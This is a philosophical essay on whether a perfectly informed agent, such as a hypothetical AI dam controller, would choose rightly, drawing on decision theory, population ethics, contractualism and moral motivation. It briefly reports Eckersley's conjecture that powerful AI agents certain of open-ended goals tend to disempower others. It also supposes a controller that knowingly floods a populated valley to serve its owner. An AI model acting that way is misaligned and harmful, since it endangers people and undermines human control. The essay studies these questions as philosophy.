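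If Eve decides about the pieces one after another, she can avoid taking every piece by binding herself in advance to take, say, only the first million. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Each knows that he can't influence the others, so he does best by telling her to take his piece. An evidential decision theorist might refuse a piece because refusing would be evidence that the other advisers will refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

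Foreseeing her later choices would not help Eve. If she foresees that she will take infinitely many more pieces, she has nothing to lose by taking this one. If she foresees that she will stop, she can safely take this one.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the principle behind this defense, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that someone could exploit agents like Eve through a series of trades, even though these agents' preferences have no obvious defect.

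### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have asked whether a perfect being could choose from an endless series of better and better worlds. In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) imagine Jove, who is good, all-powerful and all-knowing. He rejects unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some lives are not worth living, and numbers the rest from the worst upward. He then uses a random device to select one, and the result is world 777.

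The Howard-Snyders argue that nobody could be morally better than Jove just by creating a better world. Juno uses a device identical to Jove's and gets world 999, but she is only luckier. Thor deliberately creates world 888 because it is better than Jove's world, 777. If his principle is never to create a world when a better one is available, it also rules out 888 and every other world, so anyone who followed it would create nothing. The Howard-Snyders consider that far worse than using the device. They add that Jove didn't need the device and could have picked a world arbitrarily.

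William Rowe replied that Thor is morally better because he has a higher standard: he won't settle for any world below 888, while Jove will settle for 777. In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), the Howard-Snyders ask why Thor sets his minimum at 888. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, he has the same reason to reject 888 for 889. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. Thor might have a stricter principle for deciding which worlds are acceptable, but if there are only finitely many reasonable principles, Jove could already be using the strictest. Rowe's reply therefore works only if there is an endless series of ever stricter principles, each of which it is reasonable to follow without moving on to the next. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to think such a series exists.

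Rowe thought the lack of a best world counted against the existence of a perfect creator. In *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism*, Kraay (2005) describes the central chapter of Rowe's book *Can God Be Free?* as, in effect, an argument for atheism that needs no evidence from experience.

The Howard-Snyders have a good answer to Rowe about Thor, but they defend only Jove's character and agree that he could have created a better world. Even if they are right, no option in this case is best, so even a perfectly informed and perfectly good agent could not choose a best one.

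An AI at a dam is unlikely to face such a choice. A physical system of finite size can distinguish only finitely many options if its memory is finite, as Lloyd's estimates imply. Any finite list has an option that no other beats, as long as the ranking doesn't go in a circle.

### Incomparable options

Even a short list of options can lack a best one if some of them have no ranking relative to each other. Suppose the controller has to flood either a medieval monastery or a rare wetland, and nobody will be hurt. It knows everything about both places, and neither seems better to save. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that they are not equally good either. Now suppose the controller could also rescue a candlestick from the monastery before flooding it.

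1. Saving the wetland is neither better nor worse than saving the monastery.
2. Saving the wetland and the candlestick is better than saving the wetland alone.
3. If the wetland and the monastery were equally good to save, saving the wetland and the candlestick would therefore be better than saving the monastery.
4. But it isn't. One candlestick does not settle the matter.
5. So the two original options are not equally good, and neither is better.

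In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options. He thinks the choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist can be like this. There are good reasons for each career, but they do not make either one better, and a person may reasonably choose whichever she wants.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo, and Chang thinks no single small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal,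 which she calls being "on a par". A critic can object that many small improvements together might make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart even if no single one does, just as a man can go bald by losing one hair at a time.

Others doubt steps 1 and 4. One option might be slightly better even though we can't tell which, or "better" might be too vague for there to be a definite answer. If one option is slightly better, an agent that knew all the moral truths would know which, but knowing everything about the monks and the wetland's birds might not be enough to tell.

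If Raz or Chang is right, the controller can choose any option that is not worse than another. Saving the monastery and saving the wetland both qualify, so two perfectly informed controllers could choose differently without either making a mistake.

### When every option is wrong

In a moral dilemma, an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi doctor tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Choosing is better than losing both, but some philosophers think she wrongs a child whichever one she chooses.

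Bernard Williams supported this view in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) with an argument about regret. When someone finds that two of her beliefs conflict and gives one up as false, she has no reason to miss it. But someone who breaks one promise to keep a more important one may reasonably feel that she still owes something to the person she let down. Williams took this as evidence that the duty she did not fulfill still applied to her.

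The standard objection is that dilemmas contradict the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose the controller has promised the residents of each valley to keep their valley dry, but one valley has to flood.

1. The controller ought to keep the eastern valley dry.
2. It ought to keep the western valley dry.
3. If it ought to do each of these, it ought to do both.
4. If it ought to do both, it can do both.
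5. But it can't do both.

These statements can't all be true. Opponents of dilemmas usually reject 1 or 2, because they think it's no longer true that the controller ought to keep the less important promise. They can explain regret by the harm to the people in the flooded valley, who may still deserve an apology or compensation. Williams rejected 3, and other defenders of dilemmas reject 4.

Foresight would prevent some dilemmas. A controller that foresaw the storm could have avoided making both promises. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that people should arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts where they can. But Sophie did nothing to create her dilemma. If she does wrong whatever she chooses, a perfectly informed agent in her place would too, even if it chose the least bad option.

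### An impossibility theorem about populations

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. One uses the following four:

- **Quality:** There is some population with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
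- **Dominance addition:** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living produces an outcome at least as good as the original.
- **Inequality aversion:** Bringing a well-off group down to a lower level is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that level.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher level is better.

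Thomas gives a short proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. To illustrate it, suppose that a life at level 100 is excellent and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | |
| 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| 100,000 people at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
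| 100,000 people at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

The last population is therefore better than the first. The 99,000 is only an example, since inequality aversion guarantees that some number is large enough but does not specify which. The same steps work for any number of excellent lives, so the result contradicts the quality condition.

One reply is to give up the quality condition and accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, shows that this isn't enough by proving another theorem with a condition that is harder to reject. The condition is roughly that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people who suffer horribly, plus any number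 of lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, violates even this condition.

One could also reject inequality aversion. Thomas notes that inequality aversion is plausible partly because we can get from an excellent life to a poor one in a finite number of small steps. Someone who thinks excellent lives have a different kind of value might deny that any number of small gains could make up for losing them.

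Changing the theory often creates a new problem. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed level from each life's welfare before adding up the results. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, supposes that this level is 10. Adding ten people at level 5, whose lives are worth living, then contributes 10 × (5 − 10) = −50. Adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life, contributes only −20, so under this theory it is better to add the person who suffers.

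These theorems are about moral standards, so knowing how every possible population would live does not resolve them. If there are moral truths, either at least one condition in each theorem is false or "better than" can be circular. An agent that knew the moral truths would know which. If "better than" can be circular, even a set of four options might have no best one.

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not rank every outcome on a single scale. Learning the ranking from people would not avoid the problem, because their choices reflect the same conflicting principles. He suggests leaving some comparisons undecided. In the four-condition theorem, at least two must be left undecided, because any three would settle the fourth in the direction its condition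 forbids.

A system could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or more. For a circle of *n* comparisons, Eckersley proves that this minimum is 1/*n*.

An agent still has to act when a comparison is open. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he admits that none of these is ideal. At the dam, doing nothing means holding the water, which is one of the options the controller was trying to compare. He also conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals usually will not. His proposal makes sense for designers who don't know which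 condition is false, but an agent that did know would not need to leave the comparison open.

### Never choosing a worse option

When no option is best, we might require only that an agent never choose an option that is worse than another available one. This rule works for a single choice between the monastery and the wetland, because it permits either. It can't work for the EverBetter Wine, because it forbids every option. Drinking the wine in any year is worse than drinking it a year later, and never drinking it is worse than drinking it in any year.

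The rule can also fail over a series of choices with only a few options. Suppose the controller plans to save the wetland and the candlestick. It then learns that it can save the monastery instead, which is not worse, so it switches. Later it learns that it can save the wetland without the candlestick. This is not worse than saving the monastery, so it switches again. Neither switch broke the rule, but the result is worse than the original plan.

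A controller that foresaw the second switch could avoid this loss. It would know at noon that it would lose the candlestick by switching, so following the rule would mean not switching. But foresight is not always enough to prevent such a loss. Suppose the controller has to open one of two gates at noon, and each leads to a further choice at one o'clock.

| Gate opened at noon | Options at one o'clock | What the controller would choose |
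|---|---|---|
| North | Monastery, or wetland | Wetland |
| South | Monastery, or wetland and candlestick | Monastery |

The controller foresees both later choices, so at noon it compares the wetland with the monastery, and neither is worse. It opens the north gate and saves the wetland. None of its choices was worse than the alternative, but it could have opened the south gate and saved both the wetland and the candlestick.

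The controller can avoid this by comparing whole plans at noon and keeping to one whose result is no worse than any other plan's. It doesn't need to bind itself, because carrying out such a plan never requires it to choose a worse option at one o'clock. Eve has no such plan. Any plan to take a finite number of pieces is worse than a plan to take one more, and if she takes infinitely many, she loses the Garden.

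## The best outcome and the right action

Even when one outcome is clearly best, bringing it about may be wrong. For example, the dam's controller might know exactly what each of its options would lead to, but the best outcome might require it to kill someone.

### Killing one to save five

A flood is heading for five people in the western valley. The controller can divert the water into an eastern channel, where it will drown one hiker. In a second version there is no channel, but an emergency system will shut the gates if the duty engineer's heart monitor stops, so the controller can save the five by electrocuting the engineer. In both versions one person dies instead of five, and we can assume that the killing has no further bad effects, such as making people afraid of the dam.

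These cases follow the pattern of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. Consequentialists conclude that the controller ought to kill one person to save five in both cases. Many defenders of constraints think it is permitted to divert the water but not to electrocute the engineer. The hiker's death is a side effect, since the plan would still work if the channel were empty. The engineer's death is the means of saving the five, and the plan would fail if he survived. The two sides agree about who will die and why, so better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

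Full information makes the disagreement harder to avoid. Consequentialists often say that people should follow a rule against killing even when breaking it seems useful, because people so often misjudge what a killing will achieve. But a controller that is never wrong about the results doesn't need such a rule, so a consequentialist has to say that it ought to electrocute the engineer.

The case for always choosing the best outcome is simple. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* describes the idea that agents should rank the worlds they could bring about and choose the highest-ranked one as compelling. It also seems strange for a constraint to forbid a killing that would prevent more killings, if killing is bad enough to forbid. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, gives a case in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Robert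 Nozick's theory of rights forbids you to kill the one, even though there will then be more killings.

Defenders of constraints answer that a constraint limits how an agent may treat each person, rather than setting a goal to promote. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody suffers the sum of the two pains. Similarly, in the flood case, each of the five would lose one life, as would the engineer, and nobody would lose five.

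T. M. Scanlon's contractualism builds on this thought by holding that an act is right if and only if it can be justified to each person by principles nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to understand Kant's idea that we should never treat people merely as means. The engineer could object to a principle that allows others to kill him whenever his death would be useful. But each of the five could object just as strongly to a principle that leaves them to drown, and when complaints are equally strong, Scanlon sides with the larger group. The engineer therefore needs to object to being used as well as to dying. The two sides disagree about whether that further objection should count, and no fact about the flood would settle their disagreement.

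### Building constraints into the ranking

Some consequentialists reply that they can accept the constraint. They rank every outcome in which the controller uses someone's death as a means below the outcome in which the five drown. Sparing the engineer then leads to the best outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means building whatever matters morally according to a rival theory into the ranking of outcomes, so that the same acts count as right under consequentialism.

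Restating a moral theory in consequentialist terms changes its explanation of why acts are right or wrong while keeping its verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which lying is wrong because God wills us not to lie. In the consequentialist version, lying is wrong because an outcome that contains the lie ranks lower than one without it.

Consequentializing ranks outcomes so that the right act always has the best one, which seems to save the inference, but it doesn't help the controller find out which act is right. The controller can't tell from how many people would die, and how much they would suffer, that an outcome with one killing ranks below an outcome with five drownings. It would have to know about the constraint before it could construct the ranking.

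Brown also proves that some moral theories cannot be rewritten in this way. He treats a choice as an agent together with a finite list of possible worlds, and a moral theory as a rule that says which worlds on the list the agent may choose. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the theory always permits the highest-ranked worlds and no others. He shows that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

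- **Agent neutrality:** What the theory permits depends on the list, not on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** The theory permits at least one world on every list.
- **Dominance:** If the theory permits A and forbids B on one list, it forbids B on every list that contains A.

Choosing from the top of a ranking meets all three conditions. The harder part of the proof is constructing a ranking from those conditions.

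1. Call A at least as good as B if the theory permits A when A and B are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, the theory always permits at least one of the two, so every pair has a ranking.
2. Suppose the ranking is inconsistent: A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C. Between A and C, the theory then permits only C.
3. By dominance, the theory forbids A on the list A, B, C.
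4. If it permitted B on that list, dominance would require it to forbid A in a choice between A and B. It permits A there, so it must forbid B on the longer list.
5. By the same reasoning about B and C, it must forbid C on the longer list too.
6. It therefore forbids everything on the list, which is a moral dilemma. So the ranking cannot be inconsistent in this way.

Because the theory satisfies dominance and allows no dilemmas, it permits the top-ranked worlds and no others. It is also agent-neutral, so the ranking is the same for everyone.

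Constraints violate agent neutrality, the requirement that every agent rank outcomes in the same way. Suppose the controller of a northern dam kills an engineer in one world, and the controller of a southern dam does so in another. If the northern controller had to choose between these worlds, a constraint against killing would require it to choose the one in which the southern controller kills. The southern controller would have to choose the other, so the two controllers could not be following the same ranking.

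Other theories violate dominance. One permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, it permits the first two, because 80% of 120 is 96. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the best is now worth 100, so the theory permits the options worth 100 and 80. It therefore forbids the option worth 80 in the first case but permits it in the second, although the option worth 100 is available in both.

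A common reply gives each agent its own ranking of outcomes, on which its own killings count as especially bad. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* reports that James Dreier, Martin Peterson and Douglas Portmore, among others, think every plausible theory can be consequentialized. The disagreement is partly about how much a theory can change and still count as consequentialist. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that consequentializing fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

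If rankings differ between agents, two perfectly informed agents could both act rightly and still work against each other. The northern controller would try to bring about a world that the southern controller ought to prevent.

### Three vaccines

Learning a fact usually reveals which act was right all along, as when the doctor finds out which drug is the cure. On some moral theories, learning a fact can also change which act is right. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends such a theory. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines.

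| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose names the authorities know will die |

Frick judges each vaccine by the prospects it gives each child before anyone takes it. In Rüger's illustration, a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child and vaccine 1 is worth 8, so every parent who cared only about their own child would choose vaccine 2. About 1,000 children will die with vaccine 2, but the authorities can tell each family that they did what was best for its child, given what anyone knew. If they chose vaccine 3, they couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000 named children. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 2 to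 vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3.

Now suppose the authorities have full information, including which children vaccine 2 would fail to protect. They can now name those children in advance, just as they can name the children vaccine 3 would fail, so on Frick's theory they should switch to vaccine 1. This doesn't show that vaccine 2 was a mistake, because it was justifiable to every family until the authorities knew the names.

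If the authorities could produce both vaccines, they could use the names to give vaccine 1 to the children on the list and vaccine 2 to everyone else. Since they can produce only one, learning the names lowers each child's prospects from 9.99 to 8, so every family has a reason to vote in advance against learning them. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it assumes that the agent maximizes the same expected value before and after learning, whereas these authorities try to avoid the strongest individual complaint. A utilitarian would add up the benefits, get 9.99 million for vaccine 2 and 8 million for vaccine 1, and choose vaccine 2 with or without the names.

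Information can also reverse Frick's verdict about a mine. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer, lowering the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and so has a stronger complaint than any of the others. But an agent that foresaw that two particular miners would die without the safety work would face two complaints as strong as Jones's. If it should side with the greater number when complaints are equally strong, it should make the mine safer instead of rescuing Jones.

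### Judging by prospects or by results

Rüger thinks it shouldn't matter whether anyone knows which children a vaccine will fail. Suppose the authorities test every child and find that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure destroys the link between the results and the names. Frick's theory then permits vaccine 3, although the vaccine and the children are the same as before.

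Rüger illustrates this with a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of heavy glass. He will kill everyone unless you choose which boxes he shoots at. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the person inside, while shooting at the 25 heavy ones will leave those hostages with permanent scars and lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Letting the villain shoot at that box is then worth 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 to each of them, and letting him shoot at the others is worth about 9.52. Judging by prospects, you should let one person die to spare the others their scars, but contractualists wanted to avoid trading a life for many small benefits.

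The reasoning relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that this principle is not fully defined. The boxes suggest one reason to think so. Ann, a hostage, has a 1 in 26 risk of death, but the person in the ordinary box is certain to die, and that person may be Ann.

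*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) offers a principle that favors judging by results. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts were, you should rank them that way now. In the paper's example, a stranger called Teresa can treat two boys who are going blind. One medicine leaves both with impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The other gives one boy excellent sight, worth 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with even odds as to which. The second medicine gives each boy better prospects, with an average of 0.825. But Teresa rightly cares more about helping the worse-off boy, so if she knew which boy would lose out, she would choose the first medicine. She would do so whichever boy it was, so under the principle she should choose the first medicine even without knowing.

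This principle is convincing but narrow. It doesn't rule out the safe drug for the doctor with three drugs, because no other drug is better in both situations she might be in. Strictly, it doesn't apply to vaccine 2 either, because vaccine 2 would be best if it worked for all million children, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^434 but not zero.

Judging by results also makes it hard to defend ordinary policies. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualists. If actual outcomes count, they struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, but if only expected outcomes count, their view is hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a real example from 2009, when a US task force had to decide whether to recommend routine breast screening for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that for each woman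 the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and recommended against screening, although more women would die early as a result. Officials who knew which women had undetected cancers could have screened only them.

For an agent that knows every outcome, each person's prospects are the same as what will happen to them. If it built a road, it could not defend a death there by saying that nobody knew who would die, because it would have known. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe the view that an unequal outcome is less unfair if everyone had an equal chance of the better position. The agent would find it hard to provide that equal chance through a lottery, because it would know how each coin would land and so would decide the winner by choosing which coin to toss.

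*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to avoid this problem by discounting a complaint only when the risk is objective, not when it merely reflects someone's ignorance. If vaccine 2's success depends on objective chance, each child's complaint stays weak even for an agent that foresees the result. That agent could then justifiably give the vaccine to a child it knew would die, which is hard to accept.

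### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality move without explanation from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. "Electrocuting the engineer will save five people" doesn't imply that the controller ought to do it. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "one ought to minimize deaths", which defenders of constraints reject. Logical omniscience doesn't supply the premise, because the non-moral facts imply only trivial claims about what ought to be, such as "either the gate is open or it ought to be".

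Moral naturalists reply that this gap is between words rather than facts. "This glass contains water" doesn't follow by logic alone from "this glass contains H₂O", but chemists discovered that water and H₂O are the same substance. Rightness might likewise be the same thing as some natural property, such as doing the most for people's well-being. A perfectly informed agent would then already know the fact that makes an act right. It would only need to learn that people call this property "right", and how people use a word is itself a non-moral fact.

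In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for this reply, which we can adapt to the dam. Suppose people in the eastern valley use "right" for whatever minimizes deaths, and people in the western valley use it for whatever respects certain constraints. If the word names the property that guides its use, the two groups are talking about different properties, and each is correct about its own. Yet when they argue about electrocuting the engineer, they seem to disagree about the same question. The controller could know everything about how both groups use the word and still not know which to side with. A naturalist could answer that both groups are trying to describe one underlying property and that one of them does it better, but would then have to say what that property is.

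Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In that sense, the non-moral facts may settle the moral ones. But an agent could know all the facts that settle a moral question and still be unable to work out the answer.

### What moral information is worth

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bednets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. She lacks "moral information", meaning anything that should change a person's beliefs about a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience.

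MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information the same way decision theorists calculate the value of other information. In one of their examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can spend it on bednets or on campaigns to move hens out of cages. Each $100 provides either one year of healthy human life or cage-free housing for 3,800 hens. She is 99% sure that moving the hens has no moral value, and gives a 1% probability to the view that moving one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

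1. The bednets would provide 100,000 healthy years.
2. The campaigns would help 380 million hens. If the hens matter, this is worth 3.8 million healthy years. At a probability of 1%, the expected value is 38,000, so she should buy the bednets.
3. If she could learn the moral truth first, there is a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain 3.8 million − 100,000 = 3.7 million healthy years.
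4. The answer is therefore worth 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 healthy years. At $100 each, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

She already knows what each grant would do, so no ordinary fact could replace this answer. But its value depends on how reliable her source is. If the weight of philosophical argument is correct 90% of the time, studying it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy the bednets whichever way the arguments pointed. The calculation assumes that a year of human life has the same value on both moral views. MacAskill and colleagues say elsewhere in the book that someone who comes to believe animals matter as much as humans might instead conclude that human welfare matters less than she had thought, which would make the stakes much lower.

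### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

An agent can also do the right thing for reasons unrelated to its being right. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. If he does this only because honesty is good for business, he acts as he should, but Kant thinks his act has no moral worth. The same is true of a controller that spares the engineer only because its owner would have to pay compensation.

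Philosophers disagree about which reasons give an act moral worth. Kant thought the agent must act from duty. Nomy Arpaly argues that responding to what makes the act right can be enough, even if the agent doesn't believe it is right. Her example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so. On her view, Huck deserves credit because he acts out of respect for Jim as a person.

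An AI's reasons matter even to someone who only wants it to do what is best, because they affect whether it always will. The shopkeeper is honest partly because he can't tell which customers would notice if he cheated them. A perfectly informed shopkeeper would know, and could cheat only the ones who would never find out.

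## Whether knowing what is right leads to doing it

Suppose the dam's controller knows all the moral truths and all the other facts. It knows that it ought to release the water east, which will flood only an empty mill, and that releasing it west would wrongly kill 100 people. It may still want to release the water west, perhaps because its owner has turbines in the east. Knowledge is enough for right action only if knowing that an act is wrong always keeps an agent from doing it.

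### Socrates and weakness of will

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates gives a classic defense of the idea that anyone who knows the difference between good and evil will act accordingly. He rejects the view, which he attributes to most people, that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can overpower a person's knowledge and drag it about like a slave.

Socrates assumes, as he thinks most people do, that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. Suppose a man drinks too much, knowing that he will be ill the next day, and says that pleasure overcame him. On this assumption, he accepted a large evil for a small good. Socrates thinks nobody would do that if he saw the sizes of both correctly. But near pleasures and pains look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do. If the evening brings 10 units of pleasure and the illness 30 units of pain, the drinker must have misjudged the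 illness, perhaps expecting only 5. On this view, what people call weakness is a mistake of measurement, which a perfectly informed agent would not make.

This argument concerns trade-offs within one life. A controller that floods a valley of strangers may lose nothing by it, so measuring its own pleasures and pains correctly would not stop it. A temptation may also persist after correct measurement, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. A smoker can know exactly how a cigarette will harm him and smoke it anyway.

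Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with what we observe. He called acting against one's own judgment *akrasia*, often translated as "weakness of will". But he partly agreed with Socrates. He compared the weak-willed person to a drunk who recites the verses of the philosopher Empedocles correctly but is not actively using the knowledge they express. An agent that kept all its knowledge vividly in mind, as Firth's ideal observer does, would avoid this kind of weakness, but it might still not care about what it knew.

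### How much motivation a moral judgment brings

Philosophers now usually ask whether moral judgments motivate by their nature. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation depends on something else, such as a desire to be moral, which an agent may lack.

Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying that Jones wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He calls caring only about this a "fetish", because a good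 person cares directly about other people and about justice. Externalists reply that someone can care both about doing right and about other people. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a person may start helping someone out of a desire to be moral, and later want to help for its own sake.

Even if Smith is right, internalism does not show that a perfectly informed agent will always do what is right. It implies that the controller has some motivation to do what it judges right, but the controller will do it only if that motivation is stronger than its desire to protect the turbines. J. L. Mackie read Plato's *Republic* as claiming that knowledge of the good overrides every contrary desire, so that the philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers uniformly reject such a strong claim. Internalists also allow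 that depression or weakness of will can remove the motivation altogether. Smith claims only that a person who makes a moral judgment and is not moved by it is irrational.

The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that if being rational in Smith's sense simply means wanting to do what one judges best, it is trivial that rational agents want to do it. If we then required the perfectly informed agent to be rational, we would still have to show that an agent with enough information would be rational.

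### Hume and the amoralist

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In the *Treatise*, he called reason "the slave of the passions" and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On his view, the belief that releasing west will kill 100 people affects what the controller does only if the controller also has a relevant desire, such as wanting people to live.

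Later philosophers support Hume by noting that beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. If the controller finds the gate open, it should drop any belief that the gate is shut, but a desire for the gate to be shut gives it a reason to shut it. A single mental state apparently can't be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little replies that it can if the belief and the desire concern different propositions. On her view, a virtuous person's state of mind could be both a belief that the valley ought to stay dry and a desire that it stay dry.

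The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) sets out the three conflicting claims that Smith called "the moral problem": moral judgments express beliefs, they motivate people to act, and beliefs can't motivate without desires. Anyone who thinks the three are inconsistent has to give one up.

If moral judgments express desires instead of beliefs, making one already involves some motivation, but no amount of factual information guarantees that the controller will make the right judgments. If moral judgments are beliefs that don't motivate by themselves, the controller can know what is right and not care. If beliefs can motivate without desires, knowing what is right might motivate the controller directly, but Russ Shafer-Landau, who holds this view, accepts that overwhelming contrary impulses can prevent this. Smith tries to keep refined versions of all three claims, but his solution applies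 only to rational agents. So none of these positions implies that information alone leads to right action.

An amoralist knows what is right but is completely indifferent to it. Externalists find such a person easy to imagine. Internalists often reply that an apparent amoralist isn't making real moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought that such a person uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. For example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell a judge that he knows what he did was wrong.

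This reply is less convincing for a woman who has worked to help the sick and poor for 20 years and then decides that she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help, but no longer feels moved to. She understands the word "ought" as well as before, and she needn't be depressed. Some internalists therefore require only that related moral judgments motivated her in the past, or that such judgments motivate people in her community, but she could meet both requirements and still not act now.

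Roskies argues that some people with brain injuries are amoralists, meaning they judge that an act is right without being motivated to do it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can score normally on intelligence and reasoning tests and still say what someone ought to do in a social situation. But they often don't act on those judgments, and they lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged images. Critics reply that these patients may have lost their moral concepts, or may be motivated after all. The missing skin response is weak evidence that they lack motivation.

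The internalist could insist that the controller doesn't really know that releasing west is wrong unless it is moved not to. This makes motivation a requirement for moral knowledge. An agent that could answer every moral question correctly might then lack moral knowledge, and 100 people could still drown despite its correct answers.

### Swinburne's all-knowing and free being

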